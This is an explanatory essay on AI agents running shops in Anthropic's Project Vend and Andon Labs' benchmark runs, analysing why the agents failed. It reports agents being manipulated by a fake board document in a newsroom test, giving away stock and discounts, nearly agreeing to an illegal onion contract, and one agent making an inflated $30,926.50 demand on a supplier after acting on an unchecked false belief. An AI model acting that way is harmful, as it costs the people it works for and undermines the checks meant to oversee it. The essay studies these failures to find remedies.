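For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and improved the tools. It also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

Seymour cut the number of discounts Claudius gave by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it also approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which could easily cancel the savings. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour's management.

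In other matters, Seymour shared Claudius's errors. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to their using the same underlying model.

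The agents showed little sign of working against each other. Seymour's refusals restricted what Claudius could do, but that was the purpose of having a manager. The larger problem was that the two agreed too easily. Synchronisation, the remedy for working at cross-purposes, would have added more conversation, and the agents already talked all night.

A test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom exposed the same weakness. Within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The journalists then staged a "boardroom coup" against Seymour, the manager, using a fake document in which the board suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius passed on the news, and Seymour accepted it. Having a second agent gave no protection against the fake document because neither agent verified it.

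A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. It did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation between its role and Claudius's. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent in Andon Labs' later shops has separate sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

We can't tell from the shop's improvement how much any one of these changes helped. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions and added colleagues, and its employees were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

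### A simpler explanation

In most of the collapses in the original benchmark, an agent believed something false about an order, failed to check it, and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. This explanation is simpler than any of the three patterns. Backlund and Petersson found this in otherwise very different runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 from the supplier over a $272.50 order. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up because it thought it was almost out of money, when it still had about half of its starting balance.

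The best support comes from a run in which the agent recovered. At message 245, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that it had tried to fill the machine before the delivery email arrived. It tried again and made some sales.

Each explanation would have led the operator of the 18-day Sonnet run to make a different change:

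| Explanation | Suggested change | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked false belief | Make the stocking error state that the order is still in transit | Probably, because it corrects the belief that started the trouble |
| Decompensation | Provide more money or messages, or call for help as reserves fall | Probably not, because the agent had plenty of both |
| Working at cross-purposes | Have the agent and sub-agent compare plans | Probably not, because the sub-agent had already reported the problem |
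| Getting stuck | After repeated failures, have the harness check the facts and restart the agent with them | Possibly, even though the run fails the strict test |

The simple explanation is the most useful for preventing the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept its mistaken belief for so long. One possibility is that its own alarmed emails filled the history and made further alarmed emails more likely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic, but nobody has tested for it in these runs. If it occurs here too, correcting the delivery status at message 400 might not work unless the harness also cleared the history.

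Checking facts also helped in Project Vend. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. A manager agent is useful for this kind of checking only if it consults something outside the conversation, such as the purchase price in the inventory system.

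A check wouldn't have been enough to stop the discounts, because an employee had already told Claudius the relevant fact and Claudius had agreed. Woods and Branlat describe a form of getting stuck in which people revise their assessment but not their plan, and this fits the failure better than a missing fact does. An operator who recognised it could have the checkout software reject any price below cost, whatever the agent has promised a customer.
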